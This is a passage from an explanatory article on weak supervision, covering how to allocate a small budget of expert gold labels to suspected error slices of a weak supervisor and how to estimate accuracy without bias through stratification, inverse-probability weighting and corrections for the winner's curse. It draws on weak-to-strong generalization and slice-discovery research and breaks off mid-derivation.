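# Spending a fixed gold-label budget on suspected error slices of a weak supervisor

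## Weak supervisors, gold labels and error slices

Weak supervision trains machine-learning models on labels from a cheap, fallible source instead of labels from experts. The source, called the weak supervisor, may be a small model, a language model acting as a judge, or a person without specialist training. It labels a large collection of items, called the pool, and a model called the student learns from those labels. A gold label is a trusted expert's answer for a single item. Experts are slow and expensive, so a project with weak labels on ten thousand items may be able to afford gold labels for only a few hundred. The problem is how to use those few hundred when the supervisor's mistakes seem to be concentrated in particular parts of the pool.

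### Why anyone trains on faulty labels

One reason is that human labels can cost far more than a language model's. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and machine annotation of TikTok comments for hate speech, reports a cost of 8.3 cents per crowdworker label and 0.1 cents per model label. Better models can narrow that gap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost per example of at most 0.25 cents for a model that researchers run themselves and about 36 cents for the commercial model GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to the 41 pence paid for three crowdworkers' opinions.

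Some gold labels need experts rather than crowdworkers. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking language-model judges, cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that sometimes take several hours. At that rate and two hours an item, 500 gold labels would cost half a million dollars. Other checks are much faster. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish each took six hours to verify 500 sentences. They agreed on 414 and settled the rest by consensus. Gold labels can therefore be wrong, even when they are the best answers available. If competent checkers disagree on a sixth of the items, a single check is a poor way to measure a supervisor that errs on a tenth of them. The usual accuracy calculations still treat the gold label as correct.

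The other reason is that there may be no better supervisor to hire. People train today's assistants largely by rating their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, asked what happens when they no longer can, for instance because a model has written a million lines of complicated code. They studied the problem by analogy. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label fresh items, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

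PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a ceiling of 90% and a student at 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor.

When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On reward modelling, where the task is to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, it usually recovered closer to a tenth. These models are old now, but EleutherAI, an open-source research group, also found students outperforming their supervisors across 21 language datasets with openly available models. *Trust Functions* (2026), however, describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels.

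A student model can outperform the weak supervisor that labels its training data. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only have to bring it out. Such a student can answer correctly where its supervisor is wrong, but whether it does depends a good deal on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

### Why clustered errors do more harm

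Suppose a weak supervisor mislabels a quarter of the pool on a yes-or-no task. If the mistakes fall at random, about three in four labels are right in any group of similar items, and a student that fits the general trend answers nearly all the items correctly. If the supervisor is instead wrong about every item of one kind, the student is trained on labels that follow a consistent but false rule for that kind. More weak labels from the same supervisor only reinforce that rule.

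Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their 2023 study. For each dataset they compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set was the weak model's own output. They made the other five by starting from the correct labels and flipping enough of them to match the weak model's accuracy. They flipped random items in one set, the longest items in another and the shortest in a third. For the last two they used the large model trained on correct labels, flipping the items on which it was least confident in one set and those it got right with the most confidence in the other. The share of the gap that the student recovered differed enormously from set to set.

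The training curves suggest why. With randomly flipped labels, the student often kept improving to the end, because it could learn the signal without fitting the mistakes. With a real weak model's labels, it often improved for a while and then began to copy the errors. When the errors were on the longest items, it began copying them much sooner. That last set is the closest of the six to what this literature calls an error slice, a coherent subset of inputs on which the supervisor errs much more often than on the whole pool. It is an extreme case, since every label in the subset is wrong and length is about as easy a feature as a model could learn.

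Two experiments tested students that could easily copy their supervisor's errors. In one, on a set of science questions, the student was a linear classifier and the supervisor was the same kind of classifier with access to only some of the student's input features, so the student could in principle reproduce every mistake. The student hardly improved on its supervisor, but when trained on equally accurate labels with random errors, it became much more accurate than its labels. In the other experiment, the researchers put the weak label in the prompt, which made copying trivial, and the average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. However, when the supervisors were real weak models, larger students copied their mistakes less often than smaller ones did, so a strong student that can reproduce an error won't necessarily do so.

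Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, formalize the mechanism for the restricted case of squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. In the simplest version, the student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the student can represent the large component of the supervisor's error.

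Flipped labels are artificial, so a comparison with a real model's mistakes is stronger evidence. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on captioned biomedical figures, to label 50,000 image patches of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not, and it got 27.2% of them wrong. They trained one set of students on these labels and another on correct labels with 27.2% flipped at random, adding between 10 and 1,000 gold labels in each case. They scored the students by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). Students trained on the randomly flipped labels reached 0.938 to 0.958, while those trained on BiomedCLIP's labels stayed between 0.841 and 0.854 however many gold labels were added. The ordering was the same for images of skin lesions.

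On chest X-rays the ordering reversed, and the model's own errors did better than random flips by 0.027 to 0.044. This happened because the task has 15 separate labels, most of them for rare findings. If a finding is present in 10 of 1,000 images, random flips at a rate of 28% create about 280 false positives and leave 7 of the true ones, so almost all the positive labels are wrong. BiomedCLIP's cruder judgement of normal or abnormal was at least positively correlated with most findings. In reinforcement learning, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that random mistakes by an automatic checker mostly slowed training, while some systematic ones stalled or ruined it. The checker's overall error rate did not determine which happened. So errors that follow a learnable pattern are usually worse than scattered ones at the same rate, but labels for rare conditions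 are an exception.

### Finding the slices

A well-known error slice comes from chest X-rays. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers that detect collapsed lungs partly by the presence of a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. These classifiers often make errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed case could be fatal. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that is poor at recognising toxic comments about one demographic group.

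A slice discovery method is a program that searches for such groups when nobody has a list of them. Its inputs are the items, usually as embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar items close together), the supervisor's labels for them, and gold labels for some of them, which reveal some of the supervisor's errors. It returns one or more slicing functions, which are rules that place any item inside or outside a slice, and some methods add a short description in words. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require that the average loss inside the slice exceed the population average by a set margin, and that the slice be as coherent as possible, so that a person can see what its members share. They and Eyuboglu and colleagues both allow the slicing function to use an item's true label. In a pool where hardly any item has a gold label, the rule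 has to use only the item and the supervisor's label. Because the method works from a limited number of known errors, its output is a candidate slice that may fail a test on fresh gold labels.

### A pool of 10,000 items

In a hypothetical example, a weak supervisor has labelled a pool of 10,000 items, a slice discovery method has flagged 1,000 of them, and the budget is 500 gold labels.

| Part of the pool | Items | Error rate | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
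|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged slice | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 95% |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 8.5% | 850 | 91.5% |

The analyst knows the two sizes exactly, because the slicing function sorts every item, but has to estimate the error rates from the 500 checks. The slice holds a tenth of the pool and nearly half of the mistakes, so slightly more than half still lie outside it.

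The effect of a 40% error rate also depends on how the errors are distributed. If they fall at random within the slice of a yes-or-no task, most labels there are still right, and a good student may average out the mistakes. But suppose the slice consists of 1,000 comments about one group, 400 of them toxic, and the supervisor labels them all harmless. The error rate is again 40%, and the student learns from these labels that comments about that group are never toxic.

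### Repairing and measuring

An expert who checks an item corrects the supervisor's label if it is wrong, and also provides evidence about how often the supervisor is wrong. Checks that confirm the supervisor's label repair nothing, but an accuracy estimate needs them as much as the corrections because it counts both. Checking where errors are likely is best for repairs alone, while an accuracy estimate can use items from anywhere, provided that each item's chance of selection is known. Training experiments are needed to measure how much a student gains from the repairs.

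Three accuracies are easy to confuse here. Supervisor accuracy is the share of the whole pool that the supervisor labelled correctly before any corrections, 91.5% in the example. Accuracy inside the slice is 60%, and an expert who checked only flagged items would see a figure near that and might mistake it for the supervisor's overall accuracy. If the expert finds and fixes 100 wrong labels, the accuracy of the corrected label set is 92.5%, but supervisor accuracy remains 91.5%. A team that reports 92.5% as supervisor accuracy is counting the expert's corrections as the supervisor's work, and will expect too much of the supervisor on the next pool.

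In survey statistics, a stratum is one of the non-overlapping groups into which a pool is divided. The analyst knows the size of each group and samples each one separately. The flagged slice and the remaining 9,000 items could serve as two strata. An item's sampling probability is its known chance of receiving a gold label. If an analyst draws 50 items at random from a stratum of 2,000, each item in that stratum has a sampling probability of 2.5%.

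Now imagine that the analyst could repeat the whole exercise many times, with a fresh draw of items and a fresh estimate each time. The estimates would scatter. Their variance is the average squared distance from their own mean, and the standard error is the square root of the variance, which puts the scatter back into percentage points. Bias is the gap between that mean and the true value. For a simple random sample of n items from a large pool, and a supervisor with accuracy a, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about

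√(a(1 − a)/n)

If a supervisor is right 90% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 100 random checks has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 400 checks reduce it to 1.5. Bias need not shrink as labels are added. A plain average over items the analyst picked for being difficult will underestimate the supervisor's overall accuracy with 400 labels just as it does with 100, and the smaller standard error makes the wrong figure look more trustworthy. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance, which is the square of the standard error, plus the square of its bias.

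In practice an analyst draws one sample and never learns the true value, so they cannot observe the bias or variance of their method. A replay experiment makes both measurable. Researchers take a pool that is fully gold-labeled, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the method being tested selects that item. They can then run the method thousands of times and compare its estimates with the value computed from all the labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) does this for regression coefficients, and the procedure also works for accuracy. The paper uses three archives of between 2,974 and 4,271 items each, with budgets of 300 to 500 human annotations. Each main setting is repeated 2,000 times with the corpus and the language model's outputs held fixed, so the estimates vary only because different labels are revealed. A replay cannot show whether the archived labels are correct.

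## Tests of whether suspected error slices are real

Some group of items in a pool will always look more error-prone than the rest, even if the supervisor has no real weak spot. A team spending gold labels on a candidate slice therefore needs to know how often such candidates are real. Most published tests measure whether a method can recover a slice that the researchers already know exists, which is easier.

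### Planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built an early large-scale test of this kind in 2022, along with their own method, Domino. The test has 1,235 settings drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a labelled dataset, a model, and at least one slice on which the model does badly. Some slices are rare subclasses that make up 1% to 10% of their class. In others, up to 30% of the labels are wrong. In the rest, a correlation that the model learned to rely on does not hold, as in X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

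Each method receives the model's predictions and the true labels for one set of items, then ranks a second set by how strongly each item seems to belong to the slices it has found. The score is precision-at-10, the share of the ten top-ranked items that belong to the planted slice. Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the settings, while existing methods did so in at most 23%. For some settings the researchers simulated the model's predictions instead of training a model, so that errors outside the planted slice fell at random. A trained model may have weak spots that nobody planted, and finding one of those would not raise a method's score.

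Yu and colleagues used the 886 publicly available settings. Their method links each item to its nearest neighbours and picks a group of limited size with a high total loss and many links among its members. It beat Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on all three types of slice. The figures are precision-at-10, in percent.

| Method | Broken correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
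| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

Even with the best method, about four in ten of the top-ranked items lie outside the planted slice, and on broken correlations more than half do. Items ranked below the top ten can match the planted slice much less well, which matters to a team that plans to check items throughout the suspected slice.

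Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured both in *CB-SLICE*. Their method works on models that first predict named features of an image, such as "medium size", and then use those features to predict the class. It takes the images the model got wrong, finds the features that most affect the model's answers, and clusters the images by their scores on those features. On four image datasets, each with two known error slices, its precision-at-10 averaged between 0.78 and 1.0 over five training runs, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models.

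The gap was much wider for the share of the whole discovered slice that belonged to the known one. On a dataset of bird photographs, Domino had a precision-at-10 of 0.72 on one model, but only 17% of its slice belonged to the target group, so an expert checking random members would have seen birds outside that group about five times in six. CB-SLICE's share was between 66% and 95%, but it had an advantage because it clusters only known errors, while Domino also has to sort the items that the model got right.

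A known error slice can also contain mostly correct answers. Land birds photographed over water are a standard error slice in this dataset, but Konforti and colleagues report that the model classified about 80% of them correctly. If that model were a weak supervisor, about four out of five gold labels used on this slice would only confirm its labels.

Every setting in these benchmarks contains a real slice, so the scores measure how often a method finds an existing slice but not how often it raises a false alarm. CB-SLICE also returned slices that matched no known group. One of them, a set of handwritten 3s that the model misclassified as 2s, looks like a real discovery. But Konforti and colleagues could judge such slices only by looking at examples, and they acknowledge that some of the slices their method finds are noise.

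### Checking what people conclude from a slice

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, came closer to measuring false alarms. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, among them giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices, and the researchers made another 20 from randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning background looked at 12 slices each, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, a student saw 20 images and wrote down the group on which the model seemed to fail, for example "broccoli on pizza". The students wrote 180 hypotheses in total, three for each slice.

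The researchers then searched the dataset for images that fitted each description, checked the results by hand and kept up to 40. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they could not find 15 matching images. Of the remaining 136, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for slices from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors, and only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Some individual verdicts are probably wrong, because an accuracy near 50% measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 13 points.

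In this study, checking by eye whether a slice's members clearly had something in common did not help screen out bad candidates. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the methods look for high-error sets, and so may collect the failures from a group that the model handles well overall. For example, twenty photographs of skis in fog could all be errors even if the model detects most skis in fog. The three students also often disagreed, describing three different groups for 30% of the slices from the two methods.

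These results come from one image model and from students, so they are only a rough guide to a pool of text labelled by a weak supervisor. Still, they show that the expert should test a candidate slice by checking random members of the described group, not the examples that a method put forward as evidence. That requires a way to find every member of the group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for this. Given a criterion such as "Muslim", the tool writes a yes-or-no question and asks the language model to answer it for each item. A search for the words "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Sorting the pool this way uses no gold labels, so the whole budget is left for the sampled members.

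### The search itself needs gold labels

In the slice discovery experiments described so far, the researchers already had gold labels for the items they searched. Yu and colleagues found a group of toxic comments on which a classifier was right only 25.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for toxic comments overall. But they searched toxic and non-toxic comments separately, which is possible only if someone has already labelled them all. For a team with 10,000 weak labels and 500 gold ones, this is circular, because the search is meant to decide where the gold labels should go but needs some gold labels to begin.

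In the example pool, where the supervisor is wrong on 8.5% of items, 250 random checks would use half the budget and find about 21 errors. About 10 of these would be among the roughly 25 items checked in the flagged slice. A discovery method would have to find the pattern from those 10 errors, mixed with 11 unrelated ones.

Active learning, in which a program chooses the items that a person labels next, may reduce the number of labels the search needs. Zhang and colleagues applied it to slices of online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. Their program trains a small classifier on the internal representations of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether a comment belongs to a slice. An annotator then labels the comments on which the classifier is least certain, and the program retrains it. For a slice called "disagree", which is based on reactions to comments, the best version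 correctly classified 85.8% of test comments after 250 membership labels, out of the 12,504 available. Other set-ups needed more labels, and one simpler classifier took 3,500 to reach 81.0%.

The number of labels needed also depended on the slice. Comments in identity slices, such as "female" and "christian", share vocabulary, and a few hundred labels were enough to detect them with high accuracy. The simpler classifier barely improved on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000 labels. The 85.8% accuracy would be easier to interpret with the share of comments outside the slice. If 80% are outside, a classifier that always answers "outside" is right 80% of the time.

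The main limitation of Zhang and colleagues' method for a weakly labelled pool is that it requires the correct toxicity label of every comment to be known already. The annotator supplies only slice membership, but in a weakly labelled pool the correct labels are the expensive part. The method could help draw the boundary of a slice once an expert has confirmed some errors in it, but it cannot replace the labels that reveal those errors. A team can partly avoid this problem by taking candidate slices from sources that need no gold labels, such as topics, comment length, an expert's hunch or the items on which two cheap models disagree. It can then use all its gold labels for testing.

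### How chance produces a bad-looking slice

Suppose a team divides the pool into twenty topics of 500 items each, and the supervisor's true error rate is 8.5% in every one of them, so there is no error slice to find. The team checks 10 random items per topic, using 200 gold labels. The chance that a given topic shows 0, 1 or 2 errors is 0.411, 0.382 and 0.160 respectively, so the chance of 3 or more is

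1 − 0.411 − 0.382 − 0.160 = 0.047

For a single topic that is small. But the chance that at least one of the twenty shows 3 or more errors is

1 − 0.953²⁰ ≈ 0.62

More than half the time, the team will find a topic with an apparent error rate of 30% or more. The worst-looking topic has an average apparent error rate of 28%, more than three times its true rate.

This is the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study it in experiments that compare several treatments, where the treatment with the best measured result tends to owe part of that result to luck. Similarly, choosing the slice with the highest measured error rate tends to make the supervisor look worse there than it is. The winner's curse also affects published results. The 85.8% for "disagree" is the highest test accuracy that Zhang and colleagues observed for that set-up, so a repeat on new comments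 would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

Error rates estimated from small samples are imprecise. If 4 out of 10 checked items are wrong, the estimated error rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This one uses Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.) The uncertainty is even greater if the team picked the slice because it had those 4 errors, since the formula assumes that the choice of slice didn't depend on the result.

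Suppose one of the twenty topics is an error slice with a 40% error rate, and the other nineteen stay at 8.5%. If the team flags every topic with 3 or more errors, it catches the error slice 83% of the time. It also flags 0.89 ordinary topics on average, so about half of all flagged topics are false alarms. If the team then split the remaining 300 labels equally among the flagged topics, it would often waste half of those labels.

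### Confirming a slice, and the cost in labels

The simplest remedy is to draw new random items from the flagged slice and judge it on those alone. Suppose the team gold-labels 20 new items and confirms the slice if the supervisor got at least 5 wrong. An ordinary topic passes this test about 2% of the time, and a slice with a 40% error rate passes 95% of the time. Testing three flagged topics takes 60 labels and, if all three are ordinary, leaves a 7% chance of confirming at least one. The test often misses milder slices. One with a 20% error rate, more than double the supervisor's average, passes only 37% of the time.

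The test has to exclude the first 10 labels. Pooling them with the 20 fresh labels gives the worst-looking of twenty ordinary topics an average apparent error rate of 15%, although its true rate is 8.5%. The expert's corrections from the first round are still worth keeping.

Confirming a suspected slice wastes fewer gold labels than the number of checks suggests, because the checks also correct errors in the pool. In a slice with a 40% error rate, 20 fresh checks correct about 8 labels, as many as any other 20 checks there would. In an ordinary topic, they correct one or two. The loss therefore comes mostly from false alarms, and using 20 labels on a false alarm is a modest loss if it avoids using 100 more.

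If the expert is available only once, the team can use sample splitting, choosing the slice with one part of the labels and measuring its error rate with the other. This removes the winner's curse but uses labels inefficiently when there are many slices. With 10 labels per topic, 5 would be used to choose and 5 to measure, and an error rate of 2 in 5 has a confidence interval from 12% to 77%. Of the 100 labels held back for measurement, only 5 would come from the topic the team picked. With a second round of checks, all 100 could go to the few topics still under suspicion.

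Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss. The team splits the labels in half, chooses a slice with one half and measures it with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This uses every label for both choosing and measuring. However, the team may choose a different topic with each half, in which case the average doesn't describe any particular slice.

Berman and colleagues compared these and other corrections in simulated experiments, most of them with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants, repeating each one 20,000 times. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equal or nearly so. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate did best, because the treatment that looked better usually was better. A slice with a 40% error rate differs from an ordinary topic by about that much. A team still has reason to correct its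 estimate, because it doesn't know beforehand whether such a slice exists, and chance is more likely to affect which topic it selects from twenty than from two.

Another correction they tested, shrinkage, needs no extra labels either. It pulls each slice's measured error rate towards the average for all slices, and pulls harder when the measurement is noisy. The weight on the slice's own rate is

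α = (variance of true rates between slices) / (that variance + sampling variance)

Suppose the true error rates of the topics have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the sampling error with 10 labels is about 8.8 points. Then α, the weight on the measured rate, is 0.45, and a measured rate of 40% shrinks to about 23%. That is a sensible guess for a topic that stands out among twenty. But the spread of true rates is hard to estimate from a few slices, and if one slice is far worse than the rest, shrinkage will understate its error rate.

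*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents a method for finding a subgroup and testing it on the same data without losing validity. The method starts with the whole population as the candidate region and shrinks it step by step. At each step, the analyst may use any model to decide what to cut, as long as the decision depends only on data outside the current region. The points still inside then behave like a fresh random sample from that region, so a test on them is valid. The analyst sets a limit on the chance of a false discovery, say 5%, and uses part of it for a test at each stage, stopping at the first region that passes. If none passes, the method returns nothing. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the weak label is wrong, the guarantee holds exactly at any sample size if the labelled items are independent random draws. In simulations and a real survey experiment, the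 method found better subgroups than existing methods with similar guarantees.

With 500 random gold labels from the example pool, chiseling could use all of the roughly 50 that fall in a region matching the flagged slice, whereas splitting the sample in half would leave only 25 for the test. But chiseling requires the 500 labels to be spread at random over the pool, which would uncover about 42 errors, compared with about 200 if all 500 checks were made inside the slice. Chiseling therefore suits a team that wants to learn whether any error slice exists better than one that already strongly suspects a particular slice.

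León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, correct the estimate without holding out any data. They study clinical trials in which researchers look for patients whom a treatment harms. They argue that cross-fitting inside the discovery method does not solve the problem, because the bias comes from picking the largest effect among many candidates. Their procedure keeps the list of candidate subgroups fixed, gives each patient a random weight that is the same in every subgroup containing that patient, and again picks the subgroup with the largest effect. It repeats this many times with new weights. The average amount by which the weights inflate the effect in each newly picked subgroup estimates how much chance inflated the original one, and most of the correction consists of subtracting this average. In two trial applications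 and matched simulations, the procedure reduced the bias and improved coverage, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value.

For a weakly labelled pool, the list of candidate slices is easy to fix if they are topics or length bands. If a discovery method builds the list from the errors, the result applies only to the list it produced. The small number of labels is a bigger obstacle, because the correction relies on large-sample approximations. A topic with no errors among its ten gold labels will show no errors under any set of weights, so the procedure would estimate its error rate as zero with no uncertainty. With so few labels per slice, collecting twenty new ones from each suspected slice is safer.

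## Statistical theory: how targeting biases an accuracy estimate and how weights remove the bias

A team that has confirmed an error slice may also want the supervisor's accuracy on the whole pool. A plain average of checks made mostly in the slice comes out too low. The usual correction is to weight each gold label by the inverse of the probability that the team would pick that item. The estimated error rate is then the weighted count of errors divided by the pool size. If the team could not have picked items outside the slice, this count leaves out their errors, and the accuracy estimate comes out too high.

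### Two errors in opposite directions

In the example pool, the supervisor is right on 60% of the 1,000 flagged items and 95% of the other 9,000, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. Suppose the expert checks 500 random items from the flagged slice and none from elsewhere. On average the supervisor is right on 300 of them, so the unweighted estimate (the plain average over all gold labels) is 60%. This is 31.5 points below its accuracy on the whole pool.

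In general, the bias of the unweighted estimate is

bias = (slice's share of the labels − slice's share of the pool) × (accuracy inside − accuracy outside)

Here the bias is (1 − 0.1) × (0.60 − 0.95) = −0.315. It disappears if the slice gets exactly a tenth of the labels, or if the supervisor is equally accurate on the slice and elsewhere. Adding more labels in the same proportions does not reduce it.

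The same bias arises when a program picks the items on which a model is least certain, as Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues warned in *Active Testing* (2021). Researchers who use such programs for training have mostly ignored it. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021), Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth found that only two of the 15 most-cited papers building on an influential 2017 study of image classification mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

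Now suppose the team uses weights. Each flagged item had a 50% chance of being checked, so each checked item stands for two flagged items. The expert finds about 200 errors, so the estimate is 400 wrong labels. Dividing by the 10,000 items in the pool gives an error rate of 4% and an accuracy of 96%, which is 4.5 points too high. The 400 is correct for the slice, but the calculation counts all the other 9,000 items as correctly labeled.

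Farquhar and colleagues derive the size of this error. Give each item a loss of 1 if the supervisor's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that the average loss is the error rate. Let N be the number of items in the pool and I the set of items that had no chance of selection. Then, on average over repeated sampling,

weighted estimate = true error rate − (sum of losses in I) / N

An item that can be picked contributes its own loss to the estimate on average, because its weight makes up for the times it isn't picked. An item that can never be picked contributes nothing. In the example, the 9,000 excluded items hold 450 errors, which account for 4.5 points of the true 8.5% error rate, so the estimate averages only the remaining 4%.

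This mistake is harder to notice than the first, because 96% is a plausible accuracy and the estimate looks very precise. Its standard error is about 0.15 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 95.7% to 96.3%, but that interval accounts only for sampling error inside the slice.

The team can check the estimate by weighting the correct labels instead of the errors. The 300 correct labels then become 600, and 600 out of 10,000 gives an accuracy of 6%. Weighting the errors gave 96% with the same gold labels and weights. The weights should also add up to about the size of the pool, but 500 labels with a weight of 2 add up to only 1,000.

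### What labels from the slice alone can establish

If the supervisor is wrong on every item outside the slice, its accuracy on the whole pool is 6%, and if it is right on all of them, its accuracy is 96%. The gold labels from the slice are compatible with any accuracy in that range. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when the data restrict it to a range but cannot determine its value, however many observations of the same kind are collected.

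*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds of this kind for a stratified audit, in which people check a sample of a model's answers from each stratum. Its formula lets the accuracy on each stratum's unchecked items be anything from 0 to 100%. Applied strictly to the 500 slice labels, the formula gives a wider range. The expert has found 300 correct labels and 200 wrong ones, which guarantees only that overall accuracy is between 3% and 98%. The range of 6% to 96% also uses the fact that the expert checked a random half of the slice, so the other half is likely to be similar.

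Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't shrink as the expert checks more flagged items. Even if the expert checked all 1,000, it would still be 6% to 96%. If the team assumes that the supervisor is at least as accurate outside the slice as inside, the lower limit rises from 6% to 60%. But labels from the slice can't test this assumption, and the search may have missed a second slice that is just as bad.

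A few labels from outside the flagged group help much more. If the team checks 450 random flagged items and 50 random items from the rest, weighting the two groups by their shares of the pool gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's accuracy, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The estimate is still imprecise, but the uncertainty no longer spans 90 points.

### Weighting by known probabilities

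Suppose the team splits the budget evenly, with 250 random checks in the slice and 250 elsewhere. The supervisor is right on about 150 of the first group and 237.5 of the second, so the unweighted estimate is 387.5 / 500, or 77.5%. This is closer to the true accuracy than 60% but still 14 points too low, because half of the labels come from the slice, which is only a tenth of the pool.

The remedy is to estimate the accuracy of each stratum separately and weight each by its share of the pool:

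0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%

The table compares the two estimates for three ways of using the 500 labels. Each figure is an average over repeated sampling.

| Labels in the slice | Labels elsewhere | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 60% | 96% |
| 250 | 250 | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| 50 | 450 | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The same correction can be written item by item. If item i had sampling probability πᵢ and loss ℓᵢ, the estimated error rate is

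(1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the items that the expert checked. This is inverse-probability weighting, also known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In the even split, a flagged item has a sampling probability of 1 in 4 and each other item has one of 1 in 36, so the weights are 4 and 36. The expert finds about 100 errors in the slice and 12.5 elsewhere, and 100 × 4 + 12.5 × 36 = 850, the true number of wrong labels.

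Item i adds ℓᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is πᵢ × ℓᵢ/πᵢ = ℓᵢ. Adding these averages over the pool gives the true total. The probability cancels as long as it isn't zero.

The cancellation also works when the suspected slice doesn't have more errors than the rest of the pool. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the stratified estimate is unbiased for any division of the pool and any allocation that gives each stratum at least one label. If a flagged topic is a false alarm, the team may have used its labels badly, but the accuracy estimate is still correct on average, although the split does affect its precision.

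Choi and colleagues tested this in a replay experiment. They asked GPT-5.5 to answer 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and to state its confidence in each answer. They grouped the answers by confidence, then drew samples for checking, repeating the draw 5,000 times for each budget and allocation. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%, and the bias stayed near zero for every budget and allocation they tried. The method uses confidence only to sort answers into groups, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the model isn't right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence.

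Weights cannot repair errors in the gold labels themselves. An appendix by Choi and colleagues gives the formula for a checker who makes mistakes. In the example pool, suppose the expert wrongly rejects 3% of the supervisor's correct labels and wrongly accepts 10% of its mistakes. The estimated accuracy is then, on average,

0.97 × 91.5% + 0.10 × 8.5% = 89.6%

This is about 1.9 points too low, and a larger sample would not close the gap. If the team knows the expert's two error rates, it can solve the equation for the true accuracy. Otherwise it needs some items checked more than once.

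### When a program picks items one at a time

In the stratified design, the team fixes the sampling probabilities before the expert starts labeling. In active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced, a program picks items one at a time. After each gold label, it updates its estimate of where the remaining errors are and uses that estimate to pick the next item. The aim is to estimate the error rate of a fixed model, here the weak supervisor, with fewer labels.

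The inverse-probability formula needs each item's overall chance of selection, and in active testing nobody can calculate it. It depends on every path the program might have taken, including its reactions to labels that it never saw. The program does know the probability it gave to an item at the moment it drew that item, qₘ for the m-th draw. An obvious substitute is therefore to weight the m-th loss by

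wₘ = 1/(N × qₘ)

and average over the M labels bought. But each draw excludes the items that the expert has already checked, so after the first draw this estimate covers only what remains of the pool. Farquhar and colleagues show that it is biased and that the bias does not vanish as the sample grows.

Their repair is to add back the items that the program already knows about. Write Lₘ for the loss of the m-th item picked. After the m-th draw, form

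aₘ = wₘLₘ + (L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁)/N

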